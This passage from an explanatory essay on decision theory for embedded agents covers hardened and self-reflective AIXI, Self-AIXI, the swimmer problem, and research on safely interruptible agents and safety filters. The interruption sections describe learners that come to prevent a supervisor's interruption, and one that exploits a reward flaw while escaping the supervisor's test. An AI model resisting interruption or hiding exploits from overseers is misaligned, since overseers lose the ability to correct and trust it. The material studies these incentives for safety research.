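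Some invented figures show why. In a contaminated room, the command "clean" gives a reward of 10 and the command "smash" gives −30, but radiation turns "clean" into "smash" half the time. Working in the corridor, where there is no radiation, gives a reward of 4.

AIXI evaluates a plan by averaging over the percepts it might receive and taking the *best* action at each later step. After a few visits it knows perfectly well that smashing costs 30. It also knows that cleaning earns 10, and it plans to clean, so it values the room at 10 and goes in. The true average is

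0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10

In the graph, AIXI has learned the arrow from the action to the reward but has no arrow from its intention to the action. It never predicts its own actions, so however often it smashes things, it doesn't learn to expect to do so again.

Wyeth offers this kind of example as an improvement on an older one, the Heating Up game, in which an agent can crack open a box of prizes by heavy computation, but the box destroys its contents if the agent gets too hot. The older argument was that AIXI couldn't conceive that thinking might make it overheat. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controlled its own computations could learn what tends to follow them. The more serious problem arises if the heat makes the hardware take actions that the agent didn't choose.

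### Recomputing what one meant to do

Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant that Wyeth now calls "hardened AIXI", after the radiation hardening of electronics. It works out its own intended actions afresh at every step:

1. It sets aside the record of what it actually did and keeps only the percepts.
2. It calculates what AIXI would have chosen at the first step, then what AIXI would have chosen at the second step given that choice and the first percept, and so on up to the present.
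3. It looks for environments in which those *intended* actions would lead to the percepts it received.
4. It picks the next intended action that does best in those environments.

The interference between intention and action then becomes part of the environment. In the contaminated room, hardened AIXI finds that after intending to clean, it earned 10 half the time and lost 30 the other half. It therefore values the room at −10, so it works in the corridor.

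The interference follows a rule, f, that turns intended actions into actual ones and can depend on everything the agent has done and observed. It can therefore describe radiation that affects only certain rooms and, in principle, a supervisor who deliberately overrules the agent, though that case raises other problems. If f is computable, hardened AIXI receives any given series of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI would in a world that received its commands intact and then changed them according to f, and AIXI can already learn about such a world.

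Keeping track of intentions would also protect a learner from Eve's trap. Suppose a learner has so far always chosen $1, and has ended up with $100 and a hospital bill only when a ray struck. Ordinary AIXI would record this as "took $100, lost 900" and learn to avoid taking $100. Hardened AIXI would record it as "intended $1, lost 900", so it would not learn from the accident to avoid the $100.

The method requires the agent to always break ties between equally good actions in the same way, or its reconstruction may not match what it originally chose. It can also fail because real machines can only approximate AIXI, and an approximation might improve over time. With a faster computer, the agent could recalculate its past choices, find better ones, and mistake its earlier poor judgement for interference. It might then conclude that acquiring more computing power protects it from radiation.

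### An agent that predicts its own actions

Another approach is to let the agent model its actions as it models everything else. Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct version, joint AIXI, which predicts actions and percepts as one continuous sequence. Hypotheses that predicted the agent's past actions well gain weight, and so affect which percepts it expects next. The agent therefore treats its own actions as evidence, as EDT does.

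This creates a technical difficulty, because AIXI's hypotheses include only things that a computer could at least approximate in a certain way, and AIXI's own choices are too complex to be among them. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail even in a trivial environment that returns each action as the next percept. For some sequences of actions, it never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a copy. But the proof uses actions chosen to make learning as hard as possible, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter also show that joint AIXI learns any deterministic environment if its predictions are first rescaled to add up to one.

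Wyeth's later proposal, self-reflective AIXI, uses a reflective oracle to remove the difficulty. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the same device. An agent with such an oracle is simple enough, relative to the oracle, to be one of its own hypotheses. The agent chooses its current action by conditioning on that action, and it predicts its later actions instead of planning them, which causes a different problem in the swimmer case.

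A self-modelling robot can learn to avoid the contaminated rooms without any special mechanism for reconstructing its intentions. Its records show that smashing often follows when it enters one, so it predicts the same for future visits.

Wyeth distinguishes two sorts of interference that it handles well. If the situation is out of control, what happens doesn't depend on the agent's choice, so all choices are equally good. If the situation is noisy, the chosen action usually goes through but sometimes changes into another at random. The agent then makes the best choice, taking the noise into account, if the chance of a change is less than one divided by the number of possible actions. With two actions the limit is one half, the same as for Eve's ray.

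*Cheating Death in Damascus* takes a similar view of situations that are out of control. In one of its examples, you can shoot a despot, which is worth 10 if you hit him and −30 if you miss. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people both readier to shoot and certain to miss. In the version that Levinstein and Soares work out, some people shoot or abstain automatically with probability y, whatever their reasoning recommends, and the lesion affects which of these they do. Your reasoning matters only in the remaining cases, where recommending "shoot" adds

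(1 − y) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2(1 − y)

This is positive unless y is 1, so they say that FDT should recommend shooting. People who shoot automatically are more likely to have the lesion, but no recommendation can change what they do.

Wyeth's positive results require every action to occur at least occasionally. He grants that this gives the agent some free exploration, without which it could be conditioning on something that never happens. His model also makes rewards depend on the action performed, not on whether it was a slip. Eve's check-up breaks this condition, because taking $100 costs her nothing if she meant to do it. A self-modelling agent that conditions on its actual actions could therefore take the $1, as she does.

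The two designs choose differently when faulty wiring consistently swaps their actions. Suppose that one lever pays $100 and another pays $1, and that the wiring always makes the agent pull the lever it didn't choose. Hardened AIXI learns that choosing the $1 lever brings $100, so it chooses that lever and collects $100 every time. Self-reflective AIXI chooses the $100 lever because it rates *pulling* that lever higher, but the wiring makes it pull the other one, and it gets $1.

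Wyeth considers this a fairly reasonable answer, because a decision theory should say which action we want to take if we have control. That defence works for an agent whose choices have no reliable effect. But an agent with swapped wires has as much control as one with good wiring, since each choice still determines which lever moves. It only has to choose the opposite of what it wants. To discover this, it needs a record of both what it chose and what it did.

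## The overridden action: learning when a supervisor can replace the agent's choice

Unlike faulty wiring or radiation, a supervisor changes an agent's actions on purpose, and an agent that is still learning may learn unintended lessons from this. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human shuts it down and carries it in, so it receives no reward. Carrying boxes is the more important job, but the interruptions reduce its average reward to 0.5. A robot that learns from its rewards will therefore come to prefer sorting.

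In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, a human interrupts a robot only to keep it dry. They call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, already has this property, and that Sarsa, another standard algorithm, needs a small change to have it.

### One extra function

In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states. The current state and the agent's action determine its reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ.

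This model assumes that the agent always performs the action its policy selects. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop the assumption by adding a function,

P_A(a | π, s)

which is the probability that the agent actually performs action a in state s when its policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. If nobody interferes, P_A(a | π, s) is just π(a | s). If a supervisor takes over in state s with probability m(s) and then follows a policy σ, it is

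P_A(a | π, s) = (1 − m(s)) × π(a | s) + m(s) × σ(a | s)

The function takes the whole policy as input, not only the chosen action, because a supervisor might inspect what the agent would do in other situations before letting it proceed. The function can also describe a worn-out motor or errors introduced by compressing a policy to fit on smaller hardware.

Langlois and Everitt's diagram goes straight from the policy to the executed action. Kenton and colleagues redraw it with a separate node for the agent's decision. In the notation of the patient graph, with I for the chosen action, D for the executed action, S for the state, S′ for the next state, R for the reward and M for the override rule, the arrows are

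π → I → D → R, with D → S′ and M → D

The state also has arrows into I, D, R and S′. If the supervisor inspects the whole policy, the graph has an extra arrow π → D.

### Which action enters the update

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that follows if the agent performs action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the *executed* action towards

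reward + γ × Q(next state, next action)

The algorithms differ in which "next action" they use here. Sarsa normally uses the agent's own next action, which is ambiguous once a supervisor can replace it. Langlois and Everitt therefore study two versions, virtual Sarsa and empirical Sarsa. They also study evolution strategies, which try whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward.

| Algorithm | Next action in the update | Objective | Response to overrides |
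|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest value in the table | Best policy if there were no overrides | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the policy, as if chosen | Best policy if there were no overrides | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one executed | Best executed action now, given later overrides | Adapts to later overrides, but not to one at the current step |
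| Evolution strategies | None | Highest reward actually received | Adapts to all of them |

Suppose the warehouse robot first decides whether to sort or go out, and once outside it always chooses "carry". Rain replaces "carry" with "return empty-handed" half the time. There is no discounting.

Every table-based algorithm gives "carry" a value of 1 and "return empty-handed" a value of 0. The shutdowns do not lower the value of "carry", because the algorithm records them under the action that the robot performed. Q-learning values going out at 1, the value of the best action available there. Virtual Sarsa also gets 1, because the policy would choose "carry". Both algorithms therefore send the robot outside. Empirical Sarsa averages over the actions the robot actually performs there, gets 0.5, and keeps it indoors. Evolution strategies also keep it indoors, because they compare total earnings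 of 0.5 for going out with 0.6 for staying in.

Like Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides, but it learns about its current policy. It is therefore a counterexample to researchers' earlier suspicion that Q-learning ignores overrides because it learns "off-policy", about a policy other than the one it is following. Virtual Sarsa is essentially the repaired Sarsa that Orseau and Armstrong proposed.

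Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values of the process without overrides, provided that the agent performs every action in every state infinitely often. (Virtual Sarsa must also explore less and less over time.) A supervisor who always blocks an action breaks this condition, so the agent never finds out what the action does. Orseau and Armstrong address this by letting interruptions sometimes fail at first and making them more reliable as the agent learns.

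Empirical Sarsa converges only if its objective has a solution, and sometimes it has none. In one example, actions 1 and 2 end the game with rewards of 2 and −2, while action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. The supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy always chooses action 3. With γ = 0.9, if a policy sometimes chooses action 1 and otherwise action 3, the value of action 3 is at least 2.8, so the agent should always choose it. But if it does, the supervisor steps in and the value of action 3 falls to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, which is less than the 2 from action 1, so no policy is best by its own estimates.

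### A slot machine that reverses preferences

The paper's simplest experiment has one state and three actions, A1, A2 and A3, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Each game lasts one step. The override makes the agent less likely to perform an action the more its policy favours it:

P_A(a | π) = exp(−3π(a)) / [exp(−3π(A1)) + exp(−3π(A2)) + exp(−3π(A3))]

Suppose the policy always chooses A1. The weight for A1 is exp(−3), or about 0.05, and the other two weights are 1. The agent therefore performs A1 only 2.4% of the time and each of the other two actions 48.8% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.024 − 0.488 = −0.46. Choosing evenly among the three would give 0.

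Over 100 training runs per algorithm, the average final policies were:

| Algorithm | Chooses A1 | Chooses A2 | Chooses A3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa, empirical Sarsa | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Evolution strategies | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 | −0.54 |

The three table-based algorithms correctly learn that performing A1 earns the most, so they choose it, but the override rarely lets them perform it. Empirical Sarsa does no better than the others because it allows only for overrides at later steps, and this game has none. REINFORCE, an early algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, did worst. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

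### Larger experiments

In a second experiment, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and gets the other task 10% of the time. Completing the task earns nothing in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either case. Before the real task, a supervisor tests the agent's policy, and if the test reveals the exploit, the agent has to abort and loses 3.

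For each algorithm, all 100 runs ended with the same policy. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw and met the supervisor every time. Given the stated rewards and probabilities, this policy earns an average of −2.6 per game. Empirical Sarsa's policy earns 0.6, less than the 1.8 an honest agent would earn by completing the real task. Evolution strategies needed far more training but found a policy that exploits the flaw without being overridden and earns 2.7.

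Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the most desirable here, because their failed attempts alert the supervisor to the flaw. This is a good argument while someone is watching and the override works. If the override fails, these agents' training will not have discouraged the exploit.

The other two experiments use small grids in which the agent has to reach a goal. In one, a supervisor may halt the agent on the way, and the agent can prevent this. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which a random action replaces its choice 90% of the time. The random action usually leads away from the goal.

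| Algorithm | Prevents the interruption | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The final policies were consistent across runs, though virtual Sarsa fluctuated during training in the interruption task. A designer would want "no" in both columns, but none of the algorithms has it in both.

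### The missing arrow

The whisky and the supervisor have the same place in the graph. Each changes M, the rule that turns chosen actions into executed ones, or determines when M applies. An algorithm that ignores M therefore doesn't account for how either one affects the executed action.

Langlois and Everitt explain the difference between the algorithms by the graph in which each one optimises. Adapting a policy to M can help only if M affects some reward by two routes, one through the policy and one that bypasses it. The true graph has both, since M → D → R does not go through the policy. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to a policy that is optimal in a different graph, where the agent always performs the action it chooses. That graph has no arrow M → D, and the policy has no separate influence on what the supervisor does, so the agent gains nothing there from knowing about the override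 or trying to change it.

This graph describes the warehouse incorrectly. The robot goes out as if it would certainly bring back a box, no matter how often a human has carried the robot back inside. Ordinary AIXI makes the same error when it returns to the contaminated room. But the human may want the robot to choose its job as though it never rained, and the false graph produces this behaviour without a penalty or a rule about supervisors.

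Indifference is a disadvantage when the agent should anticipate the change. A robot that ignores modifications to its actions will not protect its motors, even if it has plenty of experience of what happens when they fail. Orseau and Armstrong mention another case, in which operators switch an agent off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should not resist, but it should avoid being in the middle of a delicate task at that time. They suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

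Designers can sometimes separate the two kinds of change by deciding what the algorithm records. If the whisky agent records the action it *chose*, its random stumbling counts as part of the environment's response to that choice. Q-learning then learns that choices work badly after whisky, and the agent avoids drinking it. When a supervisor steps in, the designers can still record the *executed* action, so the agent stays indifferent to supervision. This works only if the change depends on what the policy does in the current state, and someone must sort the changes into the right categories beforehand.

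### Do current training methods fit the analysis?

Much recent work on overrides uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which, like REINFORCE, adjusts the policy directly. It makes a choice more likely if the results were better than a second network, the critic, predicted. Langlois and Everitt's theorems don't cover such methods, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether they could be made safely interruptible. We can still predict the effect of overrides by asking, as before, which action gets the credit. If PPO credits the chosen action with whatever reward follows, the override is part of the environment, and the policy should adapt to it.

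Several robotics teams rely on this, using a safety filter (a program that replaces dangerous actions) as the supervisor. *FAITH* (2026) updates the policy with PPO, using the probability of the chosen action and the rewards earned with the filter running, and describes the policy as adapting to interventions. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train four-legged robots for a game in which each tries to reach the other's touchdown line. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. The team trains a filter first, then the players with the filter in place. In simulation, their robots won more often than robots trained with eight other safe-learning methods.

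Adaptation is desirable here because the robots keep the same filter after deployment. If a supervisor is present only during training, the adapted policy can depend on help it no longer gets, a risk that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes for filters. If the filter is added only after training, the policy may keep attempting unsafe actions, which leads to harmful overrides, according to studies cited in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025).

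Even a method that should adapt may receive too little information to do so. Suppose a filter limits a steering command to 5. Choices of 6 and 9 both become 5 and earn the same reward, so the reward gives the learner no signal to move from 9 towards 6. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They compare treating the filter as part of the environment with treating it as the last stage of the policy, so that the executed action counts as the policy's own. The best achievable values are the same under mild assumptions, but aliasing does more harm when the filter is part of the policy, unless the designer corrects for it.

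A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. At 0.1 per unit, the penalty would be 0.1 for choosing 6 and 0.4 for choosing 9. This gives the agent a direct reason to avoid correction, the opposite of what Orseau and Armstrong wanted. Such a penalty makes sense if each correction shows that the choice was bad. In the warehouse, it would only strengthen the robot's incentive to stay indoors.

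Corrections alone can also provide too little information to learn from. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander whose supervisor intervenes if it descends too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid interventions never landed. The paper's own method also keeps the new policy close to an earlier one that already reflected some knowledge of the task, and the resulting policy landed successfully.

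*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends Langlois and Everitt's model to drones that cannot observe everything around them. The policy has a memory and is trained with PPO. Its updates leave out choices that a supervisor replaced, but the critic still learns from what the drone actually did.

The warehouse arithmetic suggests that this would not make the robot indifferent to overrides, although it might seem to. The robot would not be penalised for choosing "carry" in the rain, but the critic would learn that being outside is worth 0.5, so the earlier choice to go out would still rank below sorting. The method should therefore behave like empirical Sarsa and adapt to later overrides. Conrad and colleagues do not test this, since their training interruptions come at random times that the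 drone cannot influence.

Conrad and colleagues study what happens when the supervisor hands back control. The drone's memory then contains the results of manoeuvres the drone did not choose. They ran simulations in matched pairs, one with an interruption and one without. With a standard policy, in 15% of the pairs they counted, the interrupted drone collided after the handover and its uninterrupted counterpart did not. Putting the memory of an interrupted drone into one that had flown undisturbed also raised the collision rate, so the changed flight path was not the only cause. Erasing the memory at the handover made things worse.

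The policy performed better when its input included the action it had last proposed and whether a supervisor had replaced it. Three designs that process this information separately from the drone's other observations reduced the 15% to between 4% and 6%. All the policies, including the standard one, were trained with interruptions, so this training alone does not explain the improvement. The simulations were two-dimensional, and Conrad and colleagues say that more training runs would make the results more robust.

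## The swimmer: planning when one's own later choices are uncertain

A robot that predicts its own behaviour can learn to stay out of rooms where radiation makes it smash things. But such predictions can also keep an agent from doing something safe. Wyeth shows this with an example he credits to the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor.

An agent on an island would like to be on another island nearby. It is an excellent swimmer, so it could jump in and swim across. But once in the water, it could also choose to sink and drown, and it would much rather stay home than drown.

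The best plan is to jump in and then swim. An agent that plans all its actions in advance will do this. But an agent that chooses only its next action, and predicts the rest, has to estimate how likely it is to swim once it is in the water.

### How much self-trust the jump requires

Suppose that reaching the other island is worth 10, staying at home is worth 0 and drowning is worth −90. Let p be the agent's probability that it will swim after jumping. The value of jumping is then

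planning ahead: max(10, −90) = 10

predicting the later choice: 10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90

The agent that predicts itself jumps only if p is greater than 0.9. In general, if the crossing gains G and drowning loses L, p has to be greater than L/(L + G). With a gain of 10, the requirement rises quickly with the danger:

| Loss from drowning | Self-trust needed before jumping |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
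| 90 | 90% |
| 990 | 99% |
| 9,990 | 99.9% |

A long swim requires even more confidence in each stroke. If the crossing takes 20 strokes and the agent could give up at any of them, it must be about 99.5% confident of completing each stroke to be 90% confident of arriving.

In the water, the agent would compare 10 with −90 and swim. Its doubt is therefore unfounded, but it can only find this out by jumping. Suppose it estimates p as (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successful crossings, a standard rule for someone who starts with no information. It would need nine crossings to get above 0.9, but it never makes the first because its estimate starts at 0.5.

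Wyeth points out that similar uncertainty discourages any Bayesian agent from exploring if it thinks the world may contain inescapable traps. The swimmer's case is more jarring because the trap is a choice the agent itself would never make.

### Can a deliberating agent predict its own acts?

Some philosophers would object to giving p any value, because they think an agent's decision model should not contain probabilities for acts the agent has not yet decided on. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction".

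Spohn, who stated the principle in 1977, explains it by the order in which beliefs and intentions arise. An agent first forms an intention from its desires and its beliefs about the rest of the world. It can then conclude that it will probably do what it intends, but that conclusion comes too late to help form the intention, so the model can leave it out. An act therefore has no parents in the agent's graph, because a parent would require a probability for the act given each of the parent's values.

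Spohn later raised two doubts about his own principle. One arises because people often adopt strategies, deciding now to let a later action depend on what they learn. Someone who decides to take an umbrella if the forecast is for rain, and who thinks such a forecast is 30% likely, thereby assigns a probability of 0.3 to taking an umbrella.

However, an agent can make its later acts depend only on what it will know at the time, so not every link between acts and circumstances is a strategy. In Spohn's example, he has lost his glasses. Ideally he would look in his office if he left them there and in the fridge if he left them in the fridge, but he can't follow this rule because he doesn't know where they are.

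Spohn's other reason for doubt is that people can predict what others will do, and they know far more about themselves. He is sure that he will brush his teeth tonight and drive on the right tomorrow, and that he will not hike through a gorge that frightens him. The first two are under his rational control, so in predicting them he predicts that he will still see good reason to do them. If fear would keep him out of the gorge whatever he thought, staying out is an event his decision model has to take into account, like the weather, rather than an action.

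In the end, Spohn accepts probabilities for later acts but keeps the principle for the act the agent is deciding on now. His full graph contains a probability for that act too, but he removes the current decision node before comparing the options, as he does for Nora and the toxin. The agent's belief about what it will decide therefore doesn't affect which option is best. Spohn says Rabinowicz considered this the stronger of his two original arguments for the principle.

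On this account, the swimmer should predict its choice in the water by asking what it will want there. It will want to swim, so p is close to 1 and it should jump. A lower p would make sense if something such as panic or water in its circuits threatened the swimmer's control.

This answer assumes, as Spohn's model does, that the agent will stay rational, which gives irrational acts a probability of zero. An agent that has to learn from experience how it behaves cannot start with that assumption.

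### Which later acts count as evidence

An agent with beliefs about its later acts can also treat those acts as evidence about the world. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, work out the consequences for an agent that alternates between acting and observing over a fixed number of steps. A hidden state, s, can influence the agent's actions and percepts. The agent's model gives every action a probability above zero so that the agent can condition on any of them.

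Let h be the history so far, a the next action, e the next percept and π the policy. The value of an action is

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | ...) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e, next action under π)]

where the sum runs over the possible percepts. The theories differ in what they put after the bar:

- Action-evidential: P(e | h, a)
- Policy-evidential: P(e | h, a, all later actions follow π)
- Causal: P(e | h, do(a))

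EDT therefore has two natural extensions. In one, the agent updates on what it does next, and in the other it updates on what Everitt and colleagues call "the kind of agent I am".

CDT has only one sequential extension, because intervening on the whole policy instead of the next action doesn't change a causal agent's prediction of e. Intervening on the later actions cuts the arrows from s into them, so they provide no evidence about s. They also can't affect e, because e comes before them.

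Everitt and colleagues also require that the agent still want to follow its policy at every later step. This matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. With a 99% accurate predictor, the policy of looking and then taking one box has a policy-evidential value of 990,000. But as in the transparent version, an agent that saw the million would take both boxes. Both evidential agents foresee this, so they decline to look and then take one box.

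### The parasite and the kitten

Everitt and colleagues illustrate a disagreement between the two evidential theories with a parasite that makes people ill and attracts them to cats. An agent has the parasite with probability 0.5. The illness reduces the agent's utility by 10, and a doctor can prevent it for a fee of 4.

If the agent doesn't see the doctor, it will meet a kitten with certainty if the agent is healthy and with probability 0.2 if the agent is infected. Petting the kitten is worth 1. In the agent's model, it would pet the kitten with probability 0.8 if infected and 0.2 if healthy. Under both evidential theories, the agent should leave the kitten alone once it appears, because petting it would be evidence of infection. The choice is therefore between seeing the doctor, which is worth −4, and skipping the doctor and leaving any kitten alone.

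Under action-evidential theory, skipping the doctor is no evidence about the parasite. With probability 0.4, no kitten appears and the agent is certainly infected. Otherwise it leaves the kitten alone, which reduces the probability of infection to 1/21 and the expected loss to 0.48:

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.48) = −4.3

The agent sees the doctor. Under policy-evidential theory, the agent conditions from the start on leaving the kitten alone. This lowers the probability that no kitten appears to 0.32:

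0.32 × (−10) + 0.68 × (−0.48) = −3.5

This agent skips the doctor. A causal agent would pet any kitten it met, but it sees the doctor because it values going untreated at −5 + 0.6 = −4.4.

Everitt and colleagues explain that an agent that would leave a kitten alone is less likely to have the parasite. But their figure of −3.5 also depends on how the model handles cases where no kitten appears. The agent still chooses "yes" or "no" in those cases, with equal probability, although the choice has no effect. A policy of always choosing "no" therefore matches half of the histories without a kitten and 70% of those with one, so conditioning on the policy makes a kitten more likely. If the agent had no choice to make when no kitten appeared, the same formula would give −5.1 for skipping the doctor, and both evidential agents would see the doctor.

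The formula conditions on the agent's actions matching its policy in the history that actually occurs. The explanation depends on what the agent *would* do if it met a kitten, which is a fact about its policy even if no kitten appears. A mechanised graph can represent this fact as a node. With the same figures, an agent that would leave the kitten alone has the parasite with probability 0.2, so skipping the doctor is worth −2. The explanation therefore supports skipping the doctor more strongly than the published calculation does.

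Everitt and colleagues consider whether a policy-evidential agent could make rain seem less likely by planning to do something out of character if it rained. They answer that most such plans fail, because the agent would not want to carry them out in the rain. This reasoning doesn't apply to actions that have no downside for the agent, such as the idle choice in the kitten example.

CDT's advice depends on a different modelling choice, namely which uncertainties the modeller assigns to the hidden state and which to chance. If the modeller assigns them all to chance, CDT and action-evidential decision theory always agree. Everitt and colleagues know of no general rule for making this division.

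### Planning one step and predicting the rest

Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023 as a version of AIXI that predicts its own behaviour. It has a collection of possible environments and a separate collection of possible policies, one of which may be its own. It weights the environments by how well they predicted its percepts and the policies by how well they predicted its actions. It then chooses

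the action a with the highest Q(h, a)

where Q(h, a) is the expected total reward if the agent does a now and afterwards behaves as its self-model predicts.

An agent that plans one step at a time can in effect look further ahead by learning to predict its own choices. If its self-model learns to predict an agent that looks one step ahead, then choosing the best action given these predictions amounts to looking two steps ahead. Once the self-model has learned to predict this two-step planning, the agent in effect looks further still. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, compare the method with MuZero, a family of game-playing programs that learn to predict the results of their own planning. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares it with human planning, since people make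 plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

It is less clear whether the agent should update its self-model on an action it is only considering. Wyeth finds the original paper inconsistent on this, though he thinks it intends the agent to update. The choice can decide whether the swimmer jumps. Suppose it thinks it is sensible with probability 0.85, in which case it always jumps and swims. Otherwise it is erratic, jumping half the time and then always sinking. Without the update, p is 0.85 and it stays at home. With the update, jumping is a sign of being sensible:

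p = 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.92

It therefore jumps. But if it thinks that sensible agents jump only half the time and erratic ones always do, the update lowers p to 0.74. Its belief that sensible agents jump less often than erratic ones then gives it a reason not to jump.

Self-AIXI's actions tell it about its own policy but not about the environment. Self-reflective AIXI, Wyeth's proposal, has a single set of beliefs about the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so its actions can be evidence about both. It chooses the action with the highest

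E[discounted future rewards | h, a]

The expectation covers its own later actions as well as its percepts. This is action-evidential theory with a horizon of one choice.

The agent can use such evidence, for example, in games against copies of itself, where its own choice indicates what the copies will do. Wyeth also asks what would happen if the agent read its own source code. It would become almost certain of its later decisions, so comparing options could mean conditioning on actions it considers nearly impossible. The calculation never divides by zero, because every finite history has nonzero probability, but he leaves open how well the agent would then choose.

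If Self-AIXI and self-reflective AIXI both use reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices that let an agent be one of its own hypotheses, they differ mainly in what they assume before they have much experience. Each agent's overall beliefs assign every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other's beliefs assign it. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is part of its environment, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't.

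### Trusting one's plan or noticing interference

The swimmer would jump if it planned ahead like AIXI. But then, like AIXI in the contaminated rooms, it couldn't learn that something was interfering with its actions. Suppose that water sometimes gets into the swimmer's controller and turns "swim" into "sink". Three agents would then average the following results:

| Chance that "swim" becomes "sink" | Plans ahead | Predicts itself accurately | Starts with p = 0.5 |
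|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The agent in the middle column does best throughout, but it needs an accurate self-model before its first jump. Perhaps it could get one from swimming in shallow water, if it recognised that the two situations were similar. If the agent has no such experience, the designer has to choose between an agent that trusts itself too much and one that may trust itself too little.

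Wyeth says there seem to be inherent trade-offs here. They may be less severe for an agent that separates its intentions from its realised actions. Hardened AIXI, for example, treats any corruption as part of the environment, so it need not doubt that it will *choose* to swim.

### A proof that fails away from the usual path

Catt et al. argued that Self-AIXI eventually behaves as well as AIXI. Their argument requires Self-AIXI's actual policy to be among the policies it considers, a condition known as a grain of truth, and they gave no example that meets it. Simply adding the policy to those considered doesn't work, because the addition changes the agent's predictions and hence its policy. In 2025, Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. independently showed that reflective oracles solve this problem.

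The argument also assumes that the agent is "reasonable off-policy", which roughly means that it is good at predicting what would happen if it took actions it doesn't take. Wyeth objects that this nearly assumes the conclusion. In the swimmer's case, the assumption amounts to the swimmer knowing that it would swim after jumping, although it has never jumped.

He tried to replace the assumption with a clearer one about self-trust. By his theorem, an agent in a deterministic environment will be close to optimal if it is confident enough in the hypothesis that it is in that environment and will keep choosing by its own rule. In the ideal case, where the agent correctly predicts its later choices after *every* action and each of those choices is the best available, choosing the best next action gives the best plan.

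Wyeth has since added a note that the theorem is broken. One step of the proof repeatedly replaces the value of the agent's predicted future behaviour with the value of the best behaviour available. This is valid only if the agent's estimates are accurate for actions it wouldn't take, but those estimates can be too low.

For example, suppose a swimmer assigns probability 0.999 to following its own rule, which it expects to keep it on the shore. It assigns the other 0.001 to acting at random, which means jumping half the time and then sinking half the time. To evaluate jumping, it conditions on having jumped. Its rule would never make it jump, so all the probability moves to the random hypothesis. The probability p that it swims after jumping falls to 0.5, and jumping scores −40. The swimmer stays on the shore, although its rule would have made it swim if it had jumped. It expected to stay,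 so its confidence in the rule remains justified.

Wyeth suggests that "cooperative oracles" might allow a repair, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. His post still carried the warning in May 2026.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) agrees that the original Self-AIXI proof relies on unjustified assumptions and offers a different remedy, in which the agent takes its preferred action with probability 1 − τ and otherwise picks one at random. The paper proves that, with this change, Self-AIXI comes within a chosen margin of optimal behaviour in the long run. The change removes the assumption Wyeth objected to, but it doesn't repair his theorem, which is about an agent that doesn't explore at random.

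Random exploration helps the confident swimmer even before it gets wet. If τ is 2%, each of two actions has a 1% chance of occurring against the agent's preference. Its own rule now jumps 1% of the time, so a jump no longer rules that rule out:

P(own rule | jumps) = 0.999 × 0.01 / (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.5) = 0.95

After a jump, its own rule swims 99% of the time. This makes p about 0.97, and jumping scores 6.7.

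But the agent now also has a 1% chance of sinking by accident. If the penalty for drowning is 9,990 instead of 90, the expected value of crossing is about −90, even for an agent that knows itself perfectly. The agent should then stay at home, but it would still jump in by accident in 1% of its decisions. A long-run guarantee gives little protection against this, because every action is equally good once the agent has drowned.

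### Predicting oneself among similar agents

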